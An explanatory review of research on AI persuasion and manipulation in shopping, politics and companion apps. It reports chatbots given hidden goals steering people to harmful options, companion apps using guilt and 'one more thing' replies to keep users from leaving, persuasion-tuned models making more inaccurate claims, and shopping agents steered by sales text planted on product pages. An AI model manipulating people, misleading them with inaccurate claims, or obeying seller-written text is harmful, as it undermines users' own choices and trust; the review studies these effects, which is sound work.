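Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested chatbots with more harmful goals in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, using made-up situations to protect participants. They asked 233 people to imagine either shopping or dealing with an emotional problem, such as a quarrel with a friend. In the shopping scenarios, people rated four options for a product such as a fitness tracker: one that suited the imagined customer, a probable scam, one that was over budget, and a cheap one with a costly subscription.

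Participants then had a conversation of at least ten turns with a chatbot running on GPT-4o, and rated the options again. Some got a neutral chatbot. Others got one with a hidden target. It earned 100 points for steering them to a particular bad option, 50 for another bad option and nothing for the good one. A third group got the same manipulative chatbot with a list of psychological tactics added. All three chatbots had each participant's personality test results.

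In the shopping scenarios, people switched to a harmful option about 60% of the time after talking to either manipulative chatbot. The paper gives two figures for the neutral chatbot, 28.3% and 35.8%, so manipulation added between 24 and 34 percentage points. In the emotional scenarios, people switched to a harmful option about 42% of the time with the manipulative chatbots and 12.8% with the neutral one.

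The list of tactics did not significantly increase the number of harmful choices. Greubel's chatbot had no such list, so it seems a seller only needs to tell the model what to sell. The list may have made the chatbot's ulterior motive easier to notice. In the shopping scenarios, 28.9% of people who used the chatbot with the list mentioned signs of such a motive without being asked, compared with 13.2% of those who used the one without it.

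Left to choose its own tactics, this chatbot appealed to pleasant emotions far more often than to guilt or urgency. It used pleasant emotions in 30% of its shopping messages and 46% of its emotional ones, guilt in about 2% and 5%, and urgency in no more than 3% of either. The experiment can't show whether charm or pressure works better.

These results are weaker evidence than the bookshop results. Each of the six groups had only about 39 people, and participants were acting out a customer's needs with nothing to lose. The neutral chatbot's rate of harmful switches also suggests that the scenarios were confusing, or that GPT-4o gave some poor advice even without a hidden goal.

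### Predicting who will be moved

A company could improve a sales chatbot more quickly if software could predict which conversations change people's minds. Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, tested whether software can do this, using conversations with 1,035 people in the US and the UK. Each person asked GPT-4o for advice on an everyday matter, such as whether to start investing. In some conversations the chatbot had a hidden goal, either harmful or benevolent. Before and after the conversation, participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with a related statement, such as that investing more money is generally beneficial even when the risk is high.

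The researchers first tried existing methods for spotting deception and manipulative tactics in text. The results were almost unrelated to how much people's beliefs changed. An overall rating of how persuasive the conversation was did slightly better, with a correlation of 0.14. Searching a chatbot's transcripts for known tactics could therefore miss the conversations that change people's beliefs most, and flag others that have no effect.

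Language models did better when the researchers asked them to predict each person's final rating directly. Their predicted changes correlated with the real ones at 0.38 to 0.46, with a typical error of about 15 points. Giving the models people's personality scores and backgrounds did not consistently help, so a detailed profile may be less useful to a persuader than companies hope.

Even these correlations probably overstate how much the models learned from the conversations, because the models also saw each person's first rating, and someone who starts at 95 can hardly go up. Shen and colleagues also measured beliefs, not preferences, and only immediately after the conversation.

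### Agents that buy on a person's behalf

People can also hand the whole purchase to an AI agent, software that uses a language model to browse websites and act on them. A seller then has to influence the agent's choice instead of the customer's. Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, tested agents running on 17 models in a mock online shop. Each agent compared two similar products and put one in the basket. The researchers added a line of sales text, such as "This product is a best seller!", to one product's page and measured how much it changed the agent's choice.

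Thirty people also chose between the same pairs, making 50 choices each. The added text made them about 10 percentage points more likely to choose a product. The effect was larger for 8 of the 17 agents, at up to 37 points. It was smaller for the other nine, some of which barely responded. The claim that agents are easier to steer than people therefore held for only about half the models, and the human figure is imprecise.

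The added text had a much larger effect when the researchers gave both products the same rating and price, shifting GPT-5's choices by 53 points and GPT-4o's by 62. No people took this version of the test. When two products are otherwise similar, the better recommendation is a reasonable tiebreaker, and people might use it too.

Of the lines the researchers added, the most effective described the product as a top pick of Wirecutter, a product-review website. The second most effective offered two for the price of one. Both would be good reasons to buy if they were true, so an agent isn't necessarily irrational to respond to them. The danger is that it may believe whatever a seller writes.

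Messages about scarcity also changed the agents' choices when ratings and prices were equal. An agent presumably doesn't fear missing a bargain, but its model has learned from text by people who do. Sales tactics developed to work on human feelings can therefore work on software even if it has no feelings.

Some agents had weaknesses that people don't share. GPT-4.1 Nano, a small model, was about 89 percentage points more likely to choose the product it saw first. Ratings also swayed most agents far more than they swayed people. A higher rating made o4-mini 81 percentage points more likely to choose a product, compared with 5 for the human participants, even though the products' ratings differed by no more than 10 points out of 100. A seller might gain more from a few fake reviews than from any clever wording.

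A single sentence from the user can change how much sales text influences an agent. When Cherep and colleagues told agents that the user didn't trust expert recommendations, the sales text had almost no effect. When they said that the user valued such recommendations highly, the agents followed the text almost every time and largely ignored price and ratings. Someone who casually tells her agent that she likes to buy what experts recommend may be letting whoever writes the product page decide what she buys.

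## Experiments comparing AI with human persuaders

In the experiment with index funds, a chatbot steered investors more effectively than ordinary people paid on commission did, though its advantage over financial advisers was uncertain. Other experiments have compared AI with people who had more at stake or far more practice. Most concern politics or general knowledge, so they are better evidence of AI's general ability to persuade than of its influence on shopping.

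### A quiz with paid persuaders

Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet against people who earned money for persuading. In the first experiment, 888 people took a quiz of ten two-choice questions and were paid for correct answers. Some took it alone, while the rest chatted about each question with a partner. They knew the partner might be a person or an AI and might not be helpful. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the partner to argue for the right or wrong answer.

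Someone who ignored the partner would therefore have gone along with it about half the time. Quiz takers went along with Claude 67.5% of the time and with the human persuaders 59.9% of the time. Claude's influence helped or harmed them depending on which answer it was arguing for:

| Partner | Correct answers when the partner argued for the right one | Correct answers when the partner argued for the wrong one |
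|---|---|---|
| Claude | 82.4% | 55.1% |
| Paid person | 78.0% | 62.4% |

People who took the quiz alone got 70.2% right.

A follow-up found no clear overall difference between DeepSeek v3, a Chinese model, and the human persuaders, although DeepSeek was better at misleading people. This evidence is weaker because the researchers reused the human results from the first experiment.

Claude's lead over human persuaders was about 13 points on the first question and shrank by about a point with each further question. The drop came mainly from questions where Claude argued for the wrong answer. After quiz takers had stayed confident of the right answer while Claude argued against it, they went along with Claude 60.5% of the time, down from 72.6%. The same experience with a human persuader made no measurable difference. Quiz takers seem to have learned that Claude was unreliable, but it would still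 have led by about four points on the last question.

### Debaters and canvassers

The paid persuaders in the quiz were fairly weak opponents. They wrote about 14 words per question, while Claude wrote 70. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recruited much stronger persuaders for *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*.

In the first three of the four experiments, people in the UK rated how much they agreed with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it in a typed conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers did not tell participants whether they were talking to a person or to one of several leading AI models. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

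Some of the human persuaders were ordinary online workers, and others were the best performers from a four-round tournament with 1,154 entrants. The 56 elite debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters chose the policies themselves, spent about eight paid hours preparing, and competed for a top prize of £1,000. The canvassers worked for a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations with members of the public.

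| Human persuaders | Number | Rise in agreement | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The AI raised agreement by about 13 points. Among people who had opposed the policy, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to the groups of human persuaders. The researchers also estimated how persuasive each online worker and debater was, and none beat the AI's average.

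The last row covers 43 debaters who came back for two four-hour coaching sessions. They practised against the AI, saw how much each of their earlier conversations had persuaded the other person, and could check what the AI would have written in their place. Afterwards they made 54% more factual claims per conversation, but their persuasiveness rose by only 1 point, which could easily be chance.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a real £1 bonus to Save the Children after a conversation of about ten minutes. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the same charity. Compared with the control conversation, the canvassers raised the average donation by about 7p and the AI, Claude Opus 4.6, raised it by about 21p. Compared with the canvassers, the AI persuaded 6 percentage points more participants to donate, and its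 donors gave about 13p more each.

This is good evidence that AI can beat skilled people in typed conversations between strangers. Canvassers are presumably more used to speaking than typing, and on a doorstep they can respond to someone's face and voice. The software also blocked everyone from pasting text and kept the human persuaders from typing while they waited for a reply, so they could not use prepared answers as they might at work. Donating 21p from a bonus is also a much smaller commitment than setting up a monthly direct debit.

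### Speed and length

The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a typical reply of 54 words, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. To find out how much this mattered, Hackenburg and colleagues limited a version of the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed. Its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points (confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6).

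The limits cut the number of factual claims in a conversation from about 37 to 12. People who talked to the slower AI thought its arguments were weaker and said they had learned less. They also felt less understood and enjoyed the conversation less, but those ratings fell only about half as much.

The AI's advantage therefore seems to come more from the number of claims it makes than from special insight into what persuades people. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in the groups' persuasiveness. The experiment can't prove that the claims themselves persuaded people, because the limits changed length and speed together. People may have found new arguments among the extra claims, or taken a long list as a sign of a strong case.

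Liu and colleagues had suggested a different explanation, that Claude was more persuasive because it sounded more certain. In their quiz, Claude used words such as "completely" and "totally" more often than people did, and persuaders who used such words were more often successful. But in the experiments with debaters, the AI used fewer of these words than the human persuaders, and allowing for the difference did not reduce its lead. Sounding certain may help in a short exchange about a trivia question, but it can't explain the results on politics.

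### What makes one model more persuasive than another

A larger study compared AI models with one another. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, which later appeared in *Science*, had 76,977 people in the UK discuss one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models. The average persuasive effect was 9.4 points. The researchers varied the models and their instructions to see what increased it:

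| Change | Added effect on agreement |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in the initial training | 1.6 points |
| A newer version of GPT-4o, probably about the same size as the old one | 3.5 points |
| Choosing replies by predicted persuasiveness, in openly available models | 2.3 points |
| Choosing replies by predicted persuasiveness, in commercial models | 0.6 points |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.3 points |
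| Personalisation | 0.4 points |

The first row shows the effect of making a model bigger. The second shows the effect of training a finished model further, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o between August 2024 and March 2025. OpenAI has not published what it changed, so the comparison doesn't show which part of the training mattered.

For the third and fourth rows, the researchers trained a second model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much each reply would change someone's mind. At every turn, the chatbot generated at least 12 possible replies and the second model selected the one it predicted would be most persuasive. This raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small free model, from about 6 points to 9, which made it at least as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. Restricting access to the largest models would therefore not prevent people with modest budgets from using persuasive AI.

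Telling the model to use facts persuaded people more than seven other instructions did, including telling stories and appealing to the person's moral values. Instructing the model to appeal to moral values worked less well than telling it to be as persuasive as it could. Each additional factual claim was associated with another 0.3 points of agreement. Talking to a model was 41% to 52% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message by the same model.

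### The loss of accuracy

About 81% of the models' claims were accurate, according to an automated check that agreed well with professional fact-checkers. But the changes that made models more persuasive usually made them less accurate. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under its other instructions. The newer GPT-4o was also less accurate than the older, less persuasive version.

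The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people by 15.9 points. It made about 22 claims per conversation, of which 30% (six or seven) were inaccurate, compared with about one inaccurate claim in the average conversation.

False claims don't seem to make these models persuasive. When the researchers told one model to invent information, it became no more persuasive. But this was a weak test, because the instruction raised its share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. A better explanation for the false claims is that a model pushed to produce many claims runs out of good ones.

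In the experiments with debaters and canvassers, people's sense that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were false (correlation 0.05). Accurate and inaccurate claims were also about equally persuasive. People can weigh the reasons they are given but can hardly check 37 claims in 14 minutes.

Arguing with facts is often the opposite of manipulation. On Klenk's account, however, a system manipulates people if it chooses its replies only for their power to change minds, even when the replies are true.

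### Whether personalisation helps

The 0.4-point effect of personalisation is surprisingly small, given how much attention Cambridge Analytica received. Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024), in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, had reported more encouraging results for advertisers across seven studies with 1,788 people. In the first study, they asked GPT-3 to write one iPhone advert for "someone who is extraverted and enthusiastic" and another for someone "reserved and quiet". The more extraverted people were, the more they preferred the advert written for extraverts (a standardised coefficient of 0.40). In a later study, they told some participants that an AI had written the adverts to suit different personalities, and this made no clear difference.

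The results were weaker in a more realistic test, a preregistered study in which each of 320 people saw only one version of the iPhone advert. Participants still rated the advert as more effective when it suited their personality (0.25), but their willingness to pay for the phone did not clearly increase (0.04, confidence interval −0.19 to 0.27).

Much of the disagreement comes from what each team measured. Matz and her colleagues mostly asked people how effective an advert was, whereas the 2025 political experiments measured how far people's own views moved. People can admire an advert written for someone like them without wanting the product more. The comparisons also differed. Most of the advertising studies compared a message that suited the reader with one written for a different sort of person, which might put the reader off. The political experiments compared a personalised conversation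 with an ordinary one, in which the chatbot could still respond to whatever people told it, so a profile probably added less.

The kind of personal information may also matter. Kellogg Insight's *Is AI Mastering the Art of Persuasion?* (2026) describes a review by Jacob Teeny and Sandra Matz, who suggest that age, sex and similar facts may be too broad to be useful, and that personality and values should work better. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) agreed that personalisation might still work even though they had found no effect from demographic tailoring. But the use of broad facts can't fully explain the small effects of personalisation, because the 2025 study also gave some models people's own accounts of why they held their views, and the benefit still never exceeded 1 point.

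An older doubt about personalisation is whether different groups respond differently to the same message. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) note in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* that tailoring helps only if they do, and that researchers dispute this. Personalisation probably helps a little, more so in short adverts than in long conversations. The study of personality-matched beauty adverts on Facebook also suggested a benefit, but it had serious methodological problems.

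### From opinions to actions

Advertisers and campaigners usually want people to act, and changing their opinions may not be enough. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, ran two experiments in which 14,779 British adults talked to an AI for about seven minutes about one of eight causes, such as nuclear disarmament. Participants could then sign a real petition with their name and email address. The share who signed was 12.8 percentage points higher than in the control group in the first experiment and 19.7 points higher in the second.

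The models and instructions that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations in the first experiment and 0.18 across eight strategies in the second. Both figures are imprecise because they compare so few cases. But filling the conversation with facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions and the least effective way to get signatures (16.2 points). Combining all the strategies, which included arousing emotion and making people anticipate regret, was the most effective way to get signatures (23.7 points).

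The AI increased signatures most among people who already supported the cause, but it changed opinions most among those who didn't. In the terms used for Ana's toothpaste, the AI often changed people's choices without changing their preferences much, by getting them to act on a view they already held. Experiments that measure only opinions are therefore a poor guide to what AI could get people to do.

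### Google DeepMind's tests of Gemini 3 Pro

Few of these experiments looked for manipulation specifically, rather than persuasion in general. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) did, as part of Google DeepMind's safety testing of its Gemini 3 Pro model. It reports nine studies with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, covering public policy, finance and health.

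Participants first gave an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100, or divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one. They then learned more in one of three ways:

- **Cards.** They turned over cards with arguments for one side.
- **Hidden goal.** They exchanged at least five messages with Gemini, which had secret instructions to promote one side without deceiving them or inventing facts.
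- **Requested manipulation.** They had the same kind of conversation, but the researchers also told Gemini to use specific manipulative tactics.

Afterwards, participants gave their opinion again and had a chance to act on it. In the policy studies, for example, they could sign a petition or donate part of a £3 bonus. The petitions, funds and health supplements were invented.

| Subject | Where Gemini did better than the cards | Where it made no clear difference |
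|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Strengthening views, reversing views, petitions | Donations |
| Finance | Strengthening views, reversing views, investing a bonus | Asking to see a financial adviser |
| Health | Reversing views, but only with requested manipulation | Paying for a trial of a supplement, asking to see a health adviser |

In the health studies, Gemini given only a hidden goal was worse than the cards at strengthening people's existing views. Participants also found it more repetitive and less helpful there, perhaps because of safeguards on medical topics.

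The cards were one-sided too, so the studies measured what a conversation with Gemini adds to a set of slanted arguments. They didn't measure how far Gemini would move someone who had read nothing or had read both sides, and its full effect could be larger. The differences between subjects may also reflect the cards, which were unusually persuasive in the health studies, where the researchers presented them as reviews from a focus group. No human persuaders took part, so the studies can't show whether a person would have done better.

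Akbulut and colleagues also used a language model to search Gemini's replies for eight manipulative tactics, such as false urgency. They did this only for the policy conversations, where they had checked the method against human judgements. At least one tactic appeared in 30.3% of replies when the researchers had asked Gemini to be manipulative, and in 8.8% when they had given it only a hidden goal. The most common tactics included appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and attempts to malign other people or groups.

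Telling Gemini to manipulate people did not make it more successful on public policy, even though it more than tripled the rate of manipulative replies. On the other subjects, it helped on only two measures, strengthening views about investments and reversing views about supplements. This comparison is fairly strong evidence because the researchers assigned the instructions at random.

The researchers then checked which tactics were associated with success. People were less likely to change their views in conversations where Gemini appealed to fear or guilt. They were more likely to do so when it maligned others or cast doubt on their surroundings, such as the sources they relied on. No tactic was clearly associated with what people did.

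DeepMind's result for fear differs from that of the laboratory experiments, where frightening messages had an average effect of 0.29, possibly because those experiments assigned the frightening message at random. Gemini, like the bookshop chatbots, chose when to use each tactic and may have turned to fear when someone was already resisting. Most of the laboratory messages also concerned health and often offered a remedy that people could use themselves, which is harder to do for a national policy. The DeepMind result therefore doesn't show that fear fails to persuade, but it does show that counting frightening replies is a poor way to predict whether a chatbot will change people's minds.

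The results also varied by country. Participants in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. Nearly all the other evidence on AI persuasion comes from Western countries, so those findings may not hold elsewhere.

### How long the effects last

Most of these studies measured people's views within minutes of the conversation. In the 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted some participants again after a month and found that between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

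The experiments with debaters and canvassers had a longer follow-up. In September 2026, between five and ten months after the conversations on policy, 2,782 people rated the same policies again:

| Persuader | Effect straight after the conversation | Effect months later |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 points | 1.9 points |
| People | 7.3 points | 0.4 points |

The AI's remaining effect was small but probably real (confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3), while the human effect was too small to detect. The AI's lead over human persuaders had shrunk to 1.5 points. When the researchers gave participants a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on how much participants donated.

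An effect of 2 points is still impressive so long after a single conversation, and it is hard to explain as participants telling the researchers what they wanted to hear. But it is about a seventh of the original effect. Regular conversations might sustain or increase the effect, or they might teach people to discount what the chatbot says, as the quiz takers began to do with Claude when it misled them. None of these experiments followed people through months of regular use.

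### Influence outside experiments

In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026), Felix Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, accepts that AI can persuade people but doubts that it will make as much difference as some fear. Simon argues that getting someone's attention is much harder than persuading them. The participants in these experiments were paid to have the conversation, whereas a voter can delete an unwanted message from a campaign.

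Suppose a campaign texts 100,000 people and 1% of them stay for a full conversation with an AI. If the AI moves those 1,000 people by 13 points, the average shift across everyone contacted is 0.13 points. An advert that everyone sees would match this by moving people an average of 0.13 points. Simon cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that persuading one voter with AI costs between $48 and $75, including the cost of reaching people, compared with about $100 by traditional methods. That saving is useful for a campaign, but modest given how little a chatbot costs to run.

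These experiments are also limited because one persuader had the participant's full attention and nobody argued the other side. In an election or a shop, people also hear from rivals, who can use AI too. If both sides have equally good systems, their effects may largely cancel out, although a side without AI would be at a disadvantage.

There is little sign so far that people discount arguments once they know a machine wrote them. Hackenburg and colleagues, reviewing earlier work, report that labelling messages as AI-generated has not been found to make them less persuasive. Telling people about the personality-matched adverts made no clear difference either.

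The sceptical case is strong for outsiders who have to interrupt people, such as campaigns and advertisers, but weaker for the companies that run popular chatbots. Hundreds of millions of people already talk to them every week, sometimes about politics, without anyone paying them to. Those companies have the attention that Simon says is hard to get, and they decide what their models will argue for.

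## Observations of products in use

Most of the chatbots in these experiments followed instructions that researchers had written. Outsiders can learn what companies' own products do by testing them, reading what the companies publish, or waiting for a lawsuit to bring out internal documents. With these methods, they can show that a tactic exists more easily than they can show that it works, because companies rarely publish evidence of what their customers would have done without it.

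### Companion apps that resist a goodbye

AI companions are chatbots that companies sell as friends, partners or confidants. Most earn money from subscriptions, adverts or in-app purchases, so they gain when people stay longer. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined what these apps do when someone tries to leave.

They first checked whether people say goodbye to software. They found farewells in 23% of recorded conversations with an early chatbot, 12% of those with a wellbeing app and 12% of those from a previous experiment. People who had sent more messages were more likely to say goodbye, so farewells often come from an app's keenest users.

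The researchers then sent 200 goodbyes to each of six popular apps. GPT-4o stood in for real customers and wrote four messages, and then the researchers sent a farewell from a prepared list, such as "I think I'll log off now." Two people read each reply and decided whether it was emotionally manipulative.

The rates were 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 27% for Character.ai, 14% for Chai and zero for Flourish, a wellbeing app. The paper's headline figure of 37% (374 of 1,000 replies) covers only the first five apps. Including Flourish lowers the rate to 31%.

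About a third of the manipulative replies suggested that the user was leaving too soon. Others implied that the chatbot would suffer (21%), demanded an answer (20%) or hinted that the user would miss something (16%). In 13%, the chatbot described holding the user back or refused permission to go. The researchers had no human goodbyes for comparison. A human friend might also say "leaving already?", so the 37% combines fairly ordinary remarks with some disturbing ones.

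The audit can't show why the apps reply like this. A company might have asked for such replies, or a model might have learned them from users' reactions, as Williams and colleagues' chatbot did in simulation. The model might also be imitating romantic fiction. De Freitas and colleagues leave the question open. Flourish shows that a companion app can let people leave without trying to keep them, but one app isn't enough to show that its focus on wellbeing is the reason.

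### Whether the tactics keep people talking

To test the effect, De Freitas and colleagues built their own companion, Jessie, and had 1,161 American adults talk to it for 15 minutes. Each participant then said goodbye and got either a neutral reply or one of five manipulative replies from the audit. Participants could then press a button to end the conversation or continue for up to ten minutes.

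A separate experiment tested whether the replies might drive users away. Another 1,137 people imagined using a companion app, read one of the same replies (the neutral one was plainer this time) and rated from 0 to 100 how much they would want to stop using the app.

| Reply to the goodbye | Further messages | Further seconds | Wish to quit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Has "one more thing" to say | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
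| Grabs the user by the arm | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Complains of not getting an answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| "I exist solely for you" | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

All five manipulative replies kept people talking longer. The paper describes the largest effect as a 14-fold increase in messages, but this was only three or four extra messages and 82 extra seconds. Some of that increase is almost inevitable given the wording, since anyone told there is one more thing will probably ask what it is.

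The most effective reply worked by making people curious. In a third experiment, with 1,160 people, it raised curiosity by 15 to 18 points out of 100 but did not change their enjoyment. It worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen, so the chatbot did not need to build a relationship first.

Anger seems to explain part of the effect of the other replies. People wrote back to object ("Are you threatening me?"), which added messages and words but not much time. Guilt explained none of the effect, although several replies seemed designed to cause it. These explanations are less certain than the effects, because the researchers assigned the replies at random but only asked about the feelings afterwards.

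Many people who kept writing after a manipulative reply did so out of politeness. Of 250 such participants, 43% answered courteously and 75% repeated that they were leaving. One offered to talk again later, "Maybe after 8:00 pm EST."

The needy and coercive replies made people much more likely to say they would quit. The "one more thing" reply did not, though it kept people longest. In *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI* (Karpas, 2026), De Freitas says people are not very good at detecting this tactic. His own data suggest something slightly different, since participants rated the reply as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye but didn't hold it against the app.

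People might tire of the same trick if they met it every evening, but a single exchange with an imaginary app can't show this. The participants in the first experiment also said goodbye because their session was over, whether or not they wanted to leave. Nobody measured whether they came back the next day, paid for anything or grew fonder of the companion. The experiments therefore show that a reply can delay someone's exit, which changes a choice but perhaps not a preference.

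### Dark patterns in online shops

A dark pattern is an interface design that gets people to do something they did not intend. For *Dark Patterns at Scale* (2019), Arunesh Mathur and colleagues searched for them with software that visited about 53,000 product pages on 11,000 shopping websites and put items in the basket as a customer would. They found 1,818 examples on about 11% of the sites. Low-stock warnings were the most common kind, followed by countdown timers.

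Some of these messages were false. Of 393 countdown timers, 157 either restarted after reaching zero or ran out without changing the offer. Some sites announced recent purchases by customers their software had made up. Mathur and colleagues also identified 22 companies that supplied dark patterns to shops.

The count of dark patterns is probably too low, because the software examined only text and never tried to cancel an order or close an account. Popular sites used dark patterns more often than obscure sites did, but that is poor evidence that the patterns work. Most of the television advertisers that Shapiro and colleagues studied lost money on the last dollar they spent on adverts, and shops may likewise copy dark patterns from each other even if the patterns don't work.

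Jamie Luguri and Lior Strahilevitz (2021) tested the effect directly in *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*. They told nearly 2,000 American adults that they would be enrolled in a paid identity-theft protection plan after a free trial, and let them decline. One group could simply accept or decline. To decline, a second group had to click past a "recommended" option and give a reason. A third group faced those obstacles and others, including pages about identity theft that they had to wait through.

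| Version | Accepted the plan |
|---|---|
| Plain choice | 11.3% |
| Mild dark patterns | 25.8% |
| Aggressive dark patterns | 41.9% |

The odds ratio for the aggressive version is about 5.7, close to that for the persuasive chatbot in the e-book experiment. The chatbot gave people reasons, however slanted, to want a book, while many of those who accepted the plan had probably given up trying to refuse it. Their choice changed without any sign that they cared more about identity theft. About as many people accepted a plan that cost over four times as much a month, which also suggests that they weren't comparing its price with its benefits.

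The aggressive version annoyed people, but the mild one more than doubled the number who accepted, with no detectable backlash. As with the companion apps, a company would do best with a tactic that people don't resent. Less educated participants were more susceptible to the mild version.

In a second experiment with about 4,000 people, Luguri and Strahilevitz tested the tactics separately. Hiding the price in small print, asking confusing questions and making refusal tedious worked best. Emotive wording and claims about what other people had chosen worked moderately well. Telling people they must act now had no effect.

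The most common dark patterns in Mathur's survey may therefore be among the weakest. Qubit's analysis of real shops supports this, since urgency messages raised revenue by only 1.5%. Frightening customers with a countdown seems much less effective than making it hard for them to say no. But an insurance plan is an unusual product, and a countdown might work better for selling concert tickets.

### Amazon Prime

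The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, sued Amazon in 2023 over Prime, its subscription for faster delivery and other benefits. The FTC alleged that Amazon had enrolled millions of people without their proper consent, for example by making the option to buy without joining Prime harder to find at the checkout than the option to join.

The FTC also objected to Amazon's process for cancelling Prime, which employees called Iliad, after Homer's epic about a long war. According to the complaint, the process involved four pages, six clicks and fifteen options. Amazon had simplified it shortly before the FTC sued, and denied breaking the law.

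Internal records can show whether a tactic worked. *Business Insider* reported in 2022, from leaked documents, that cancellations had fallen by 14% at one point in 2017 after Amazon introduced Iliad, its process for cancelling Prime. The fall could have had other causes. But the FTC alleged that Amazon's leaders had slowed or rejected simpler designs because these would hurt its profits. If so, they believed that the obstacles were keeping subscribers.

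A judge ruled in September 2025 that Amazon had broken the law by taking customers' payment details before telling them the terms of Prime. Days later, with the trial under way, Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion without admitting wrongdoing. The settlement consisted of a $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds for an estimated 35 million customers. It also required Amazon to provide a clear button for declining Prime and an easy way to cancel.

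The 35 million includes people who received automatic refunds because they had joined through certain pages and then barely used the benefits. Some of them had presumably meant to join and then forgotten about it, so the figure is not a count of people whom Amazon tricked. Even so, paying for something and hardly using it is better evidence of an unwanted purchase than anything a laboratory can offer.

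### How advertising in ChatGPT works

OpenAI began testing adverts in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026. By late October they were available in 89 countries, and over 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. Adults on the free plan and on Go, a cheap paid plan, may see adverts. Subscribers to more expensive plans don't, and free users can opt out if they accept fewer messages and features.

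An advert appears below ChatGPT's answer with a label saying that it is sponsored. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) gives the example of someone who asks about recipes and sees an advert for meal kits. OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, a help page for users, lists the information that the company uses to choose adverts:

| Information | When OpenAI uses it |
|---|---|
| The current conversation | Whenever it shows adverts in a chat |
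| General location and language | Whenever it shows adverts |
| How the user has responded to earlier adverts | Only with personalisation on |
| Past chats and saved memories | Only with personalisation on, and users can switch this off separately |

Advertisers never see the conversations. They get only totals, such as the number of views and clicks, but they can describe the kinds of conversation where they want their ads to appear.

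When several adverts are eligible, an auction decides between them. OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT: The Basics*, a page for advertisers, calls it a relevance-weighted, second-price auction and suggests starting with a maximum bid of $3 to $5 per click. OpenAI doesn't give the formula, but such auctions usually multiply each bid by a relevance score and charge the winner just enough to beat the runner-up. Suppose Ana asks how to choose a toothpaste:

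| Advertiser | Maximum bid | Relevance | Bid × relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whitening kit | $5 | 0.4 | 2.0 |
| Fresh-breath toothpaste | $3 | 0.8 | 2.4 |

The toothpaste advert wins the auction, and its maker pays $2.50 if Ana clicks, the price at which its score ($2.50 × 0.8) equals the whitening kit's 2.0. The auction favours adverts that suit the conversation, which may spare Ana some irrelevant ones. It also shows her adverts when she is closest to buying.

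### Whether adverts stay apart from answers

OpenAI promises that adverts don't influence ChatGPT's answers. It says adverts run on separate systems from the chat model, and ChatGPT can't see an advert unless the user shares it. It also promises not to optimise for the time users spend in ChatGPT and not to place adverts near conversations about health, mental health or politics. If OpenAI's software treats bad breath as a health topic, the rule on placement would prevent a mouthwash brand like Listerine from advertising beneath a question about it.

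These are the company's descriptions of its own product. Outsiders could partly check them by asking the same questions on free accounts with adverts and free accounts that have opted out. But if commercial pressure led OpenAI to make its model encourage all users to shop more, both kinds of account would get the same answers and the comparison would not reveal the change.

The promises also don't rule out influence through the adverts. Advertisers can pay OpenAI to optimise a campaign for purchases or other results. The software that chooses the adverts could then learn when in a conversation people are most ready to buy. Sometimes that might be when they are worried, even if nobody at OpenAI or the advertiser intended it.

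OpenAI reported in March 2026 that the adverts had not affected its measures of consumer trust and that few users dismissed them, but it gave no figures. People in Tang's experiment preferred answers containing unlabelled adverts until they learned the adverts were there, so a lack of complaints is weak evidence either way.

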